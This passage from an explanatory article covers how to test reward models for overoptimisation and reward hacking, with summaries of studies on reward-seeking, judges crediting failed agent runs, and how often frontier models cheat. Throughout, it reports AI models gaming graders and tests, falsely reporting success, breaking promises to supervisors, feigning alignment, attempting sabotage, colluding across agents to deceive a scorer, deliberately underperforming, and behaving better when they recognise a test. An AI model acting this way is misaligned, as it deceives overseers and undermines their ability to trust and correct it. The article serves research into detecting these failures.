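Even at n = 4, P leads only because the two are compared at equal n. Selecting by P has moved the policy further from the reference policy than selecting by Q has. Q reaches nearly the same distance at n = 5, where its target value is 0.88, the same as P's at n = 4. The distances differ at equal n because a batch drawn from only five possible outputs contains many repeats. Long answers rarely repeat, so for them equal n means nearly equal distance. In training, equal numbers of steps can still produce very different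 distances, because a reward with high variance moves the policy faster. Rewards must also be compared within one method, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL than best-of-n does for a similar effect.

One pool of N answers per prompt is enough for every n up to N. Rank the answers by the candidate's score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. In a random batch of n, the answer at rank i wins with probability

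C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the judge's scores by these probabilities gives the best-of-n result without drawing any new batches. At n = N, all the weight falls on a single answer per prompt, so the estimate is noisiest at the strongest pressure, where failures are most likely to appear.

### What the test can miss

Averages hide rare errors, such as those of the reward model that overrates one answer in a thousand by ten standard deviations. With 100 prompts and 30 answers to each, there is a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one overrated answer, which then wins its batch. Reading the winners on which the candidate's and judge's scores differ most would probably expose the flaw long before the average falls.

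Best-of-n also reveals little about answers that the reference policy almost never gives. Training can reach those answers, but a short run may end before it does. The smaller of Nvidia's two reward models broke down only after about 350 steps, so a 200-step run would have missed the failure. A bad result can also come from the training method, as in the text version of the boat race. Repeating the run with other settings helps to show whether the reward or the training method is at fault.

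The judge is the weakest part of the test, because it may share the candidate's errors. Suppose the target varies with a standard deviation of 1, the candidate and the judge share an error of the same size, and each also has its own error of that size. If these are all independent and normally distributed, best-of-100 raises the candidate's score by 4.34 on average, the judge's by 2.90 and the target by 1.45, so the judge's score rises twice as much as the target. If the shared error is largest on poor answers, the judge's score can keep rising while the target falls.

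The judge and the candidate are likely to share errors when they come from the same base model or the same preference data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that reward models trained on another model's judgments inherit its blind spots, and that repeated rounds of training can make the policy and the evaluator converge on the same blind spots. Automatic checks have weaknesses too. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that models may have learned to exploit loopholes in training, so evaluators now have to look for loopholes in their own tasks.

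Experts could serve as a second kind of judge by scoring a few dozen winners at each n. If the gap between their scores and the main judge's widens as n rises, the main judge probably shares errors with the candidate reward. This check offers only some protection, because the experts and the main judge can also make the same mistake, for example if both score a confident tone too highly.

### One number for overoptimisation

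A whole curve is awkward to rank, so a developer might want a single number for each reward model. Gao and colleagues' β works this way, because it controls how soon and how steeply the gold score falls. A simpler measure needs no fitted curve:

overoptimisation = 1 − (target gain at the chosen distance)/(highest target gain on the way there).

Q scores 0 at every n in the table. P scores 0.19 at n = 16 and 1.33 at n = 64. Any value above 1 means the target has fallen below its starting value, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

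*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that reward models with similar accuracy can differ clearly in overoptimisation, so measuring overoptimisation adds information that a benchmark score lacks. But the measure covers only how much of the gain is lost as optimisation continues. A reward that raises the target very slightly and never lowers it gets a perfect score of 0, so the developer also has to check the highest target score reached.

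### Rewriting answers without changing their quality

An optimisation test can show that a reward fails without showing why. A rewrite test checks one suspected cause. A language model rewrites each answer to change a single feature, such as length or formatting, and the judge confirms that the quality is unchanged. If the candidate reward's score changes, the candidate is rewarding that feature.

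Suppose adding bullet points raises the score by 0.5 and has no effect on quality. A bulleted answer then scores higher than a plain one that is less than 0.5 better. A policy in training can gain this bonus on every prompt, usually more easily than it can improve the content.

A model asked to rewrite an answer may also fix typos or soften the tone, and these unintended changes may affect the score. It is fairer to rewrite every answer twice, once with bullet points and once without, so that both versions have the same side effects. Razin, Lin and colleagues did a related check by running their comparison on paraphrased and translated answers.

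A reward that gave every answer the same score would pass any test that changes an answer's style but keeps its quality. Tests that change the quality but keep the style are therefore also needed. For example, replacing a safe dose in a medical answer with a dangerous one should lower the score. Both kinds of test can find only the faults that somebody thought to look for, whereas optimising the reward can reveal others.

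### Judges that credit failed runs

Agents naturally produce examples of good style with bad content, because a run can fail its task and still end with a polished report of success. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a language model judge passes such runs. It used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of a database. Qwen2.5-7B was both agent and judge. As a judge, it saw the messages, tool calls and errors, but not the result of the database check.

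Quinn and colleagues compared a general hand-written rubric with one revised by a language model. The model read runs that the judge had got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrote the criteria. They used 85 runs for the revisions and 26 others to pick the best version, then tested each rubric on 62 new runs, ten of which had succeeded.

| Judge | Successes passed (of 10) | Failures passed (of 52) | Overall agreement |
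|---|---|---|---|
| General rubric | 2 | 9 | 72.6% |
| General rubric with four examples | 3 | 17 | 61.3% |
| Revised rubric | 2 | 6 | 77.4% |
| Failing every run | 0 | 0 | 83.9% |

Overall agreement doesn't show how often the judge passes failed runs, which is the most important error here. A judge that failed every run would have the highest agreement but be useless. Adding examples to the general rubric nearly doubled the number of failed runs that the judge passed. In one run, the booking tool rejected the payment, but the agent reported a successful booking. The judge passed this run under the general rubric and failed it under the revised rubric, which directs the judge to the evidence in the run.

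Quinn and colleagues say the revised rubric credits failures about half as often, but it credited 6 where the original credited 9, which is a third fewer. They concede that the gain in overall agreement is not statistically significant and present the drop in false passes as the real benefit. Both differences come from the same three runs. If the two rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same rubric a quarter of the time. On WebShop, a set of simulated shopping tasks, the two rubrics passed 22 and 23 of 47 failures.

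Neither rubric is good enough to train on. Under the revised rubric, the judge passed eight τ-bench runs, but six of them had failed the task, so a developer who trained an agent on the passed runs would mostly be training it on failures. The agent in this experiment had never been trained against the judge, and an agent that was would probably learn to write even more convincing reports.

### Repairing a reward with a few comparisons

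When optimisation exposes a fault, the developer can use the faulty behaviour to correct the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates this. The method trains a policy on the current reward, pairs its runs with runs from a reference policy and asks which run in each pair is better. It then fits a correction g, so that

repaired reward = original proxy + g,

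and repeats the cycle.

When the original proxy ranked a pair of runs wrongly, either raising the better run's score or lowering the worse run's would fix the order. The method favours lowering the worse run's score, on the theory that most reward hacking exploits scores that are too high. When the proxy already ranked a pair correctly, the method keeps g close to zero. It relaxes both preferences over time in case the theory is wrong.

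Training on proxy P would produce E, and comparing E with the reference policy's outputs would show that E is worse. The correction would lower E's score, and once that score dropped below 1, the policy would switch to A. Raising the scores of the preferred outputs instead could have promoted D as easily as A, since D is also better than E.

The researchers tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators and on a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. While the agent stands on the grid's sprinkler square, all the tomatoes look watered. A program generated noisy preferences from the true reward. After two corrections, the method had a higher target value than every other method in three of the four tasks, and in traffic it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. By the end, it had outperformed the reference policy in all four. With the standard training loss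 for preferences, the results were worse and much less stable.

The paper also proves that once retraining no longer changes the policy, the result is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless preferences based on how far each run falls short of the best possible decisions. This is a demanding standard for human raters, few of whom could reliably compare two insulin runs of 5,760 steps each. The results come from only three training runs per method. Training for longer on the repaired reward did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but in the insulin task it eventually reduced performance on the target again, because stronger optimisation exposed errors that the repair had not fixed.

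### The task or the grader

Even if a reward agrees with the target in every case that training reaches, a model trained on it could have learned either to do the task or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both behaviours get the highest score, so neither the training scores nor the optimisation test can distinguish them. They differ when the grader is absent or changes, or when the model infers that this has happened.

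In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measured it by changing those beliefs. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would not be enough, because a capable model may recognise a test and act as it thinks the testers want.

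Instead, they trained each model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe what different parties prefer. In one set, the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones. In the matching set, the preferences are reversed. The documents never show a model acting on them. After training one copy of the model on each set, the researchers compare how often the two copies use single quotation marks:

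gap = log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − log[p₂/(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is the share of programs with single quotation marks when the grader wants them, and p₂ is the share when the users want them. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

The opposing preference is essential because models tended to assume that everyone wanted the same thing when the documents described only one party's wishes. Even a model that cared only about users would then have followed the grader's preference.

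Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. For the version trained to please the grader, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed how often it used one coding style by 81 percentage points. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible, but the result still makes the method's accuracy less certain.

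They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved during a long run of reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint further and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. The models' choices in conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

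Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards with what the leaders want. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

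| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise in close to 87 percent of runs even before it saw any documents, so most of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. With that belief, it kept its promise more often than the early checkpoint did. A developer who tested both checkpoints only under a grader known to reward honesty would have concluded that training made the model more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

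The evidence comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents might also change more about a model than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues examined whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explains the trend. But the evidence for a rise was mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks.

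### When cheating in training spreads

Training a model on a reward with known loopholes can also lead it to misbehave in ways the reward doesn't encourage. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a model that was taught about ways to cheat and then trained on real coding environments from Anthropic's own pipeline. As expected, the model learned to exploit the environments. It also began to pretend to share its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, including in the study's own code, although none of this earned any reward in the coding tasks.

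Ordinary safety training on chat prompts fixed the model's behaviour in chats, but the model still misbehaved in agent tasks. An optimisation test that used only chat prompts would therefore have missed this misbehaviour. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, which presents the exploits as acceptable during training. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to other misbehaviour, probably because exploiting a loophole with permission does not teach the model to act against its developers' wishes.

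Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the exploits that the models had learned, so the models had apparently learned something broader than a few tricks. The size of the effect differed between the two models, so the same loopholes may do more damage in some models than in others.

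They also warn that inoculation prompting can still leave unwanted behaviour behind. A curve of target scores would not show this risk to a developer choosing between rewards. A reward with a small loophole may barely lower the score on the training task but still change how the model behaves elsewhere.

### How often frontier models exploit flawed tasks

How often a model exploits its reward depends heavily on the task. METR, an independent evaluation group, tested o3 before its release. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports exploits in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of these tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 was more likely to exploit the scoring function because it could see all of it.

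In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on how often five AI models cheated on cybersecurity tasks. It counted as cheating any action outside the permitted scope that a model took to reach its goal. All five models cheated at least some of the time, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. When questioned afterwards, models often did not admit it.

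The newest figures are lower for some developers. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published a test that has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It counts how often agents tamper with the scorer, reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or cross a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The table gives the rates from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

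| Model | Developer | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the test separates the best models from the worst but can barely rank the leading ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6 percent in July and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent come from tests with different tasks and definitions, so the fall between them doesn't show a trend. The large drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is a fairer comparison because both figures come from Gray Swan's test.

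Per-run rates also leave out what agents do together. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to deceive the scorer of a cybersecurity test. A test that runs one agent at a time would not detect this.

### Do lower rates mean better rewards?

OpenAI credits the improved behaviour of GPT-6 Astra to changes throughout its training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning, so better rewards are one possible cause. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence than a set of artificial traps would provide because the tasks are realistic, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the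 grading.

More capable models may also cheat less often, because they can solve more tasks within the rules. The same reward would then produce fewer exploits even though it had not improved. To detect this, a tester has to make the tasks harder as models improve, or include some that no model can solve without cheating.

A third possibility is that models recognise tests and behave better in them. OpenAI lists awareness of being evaluated as one limitation of its results for GPT-6 Astra. In another post, OpenAI's researchers say that late in capability training, the model's reasoning about graders became so elaborate that they struggled to tell whether it thought it was in a test.

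A small experiment shows how much such cues can matter. In November 2026, peralice placed Claude models in a coding environment designed to tempt them to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent.

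peralice also ran a wider set of tempting tasks, on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent, although Gray Swan's test puts the two level. On a flawed task from an ordinary benchmark, with no obvious trap, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw. Some of its cheating was also hard to spot, because its reports gave numbers slightly different from those in its code, and at first the grader's correct verdicts looked like mistakes. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. The added line may also have worked as a warning, so it does not prove that Fable 5.2 recognises tests without one.

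A model can reason about graders without mentioning them in its written thoughts. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training runs of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Another Anthropic model obtained answers it was not supposed to have, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

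The lower rates are good evidence that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models exploit loopholes less often in tasks like Gray Swan's, but weaker evidence about the rewards used to train them. A model that closely follows its grader would also stop cheating wherever it expects the grader to penalise cheating. Apollo Research raises the same question about the recent decline in visible misbehaviour. Repeating the July experiment on GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 would test more directly whether they still avoid exploits when they believe the grader rewards exploits, though a capable enough model might notice that someone has planted the belief.
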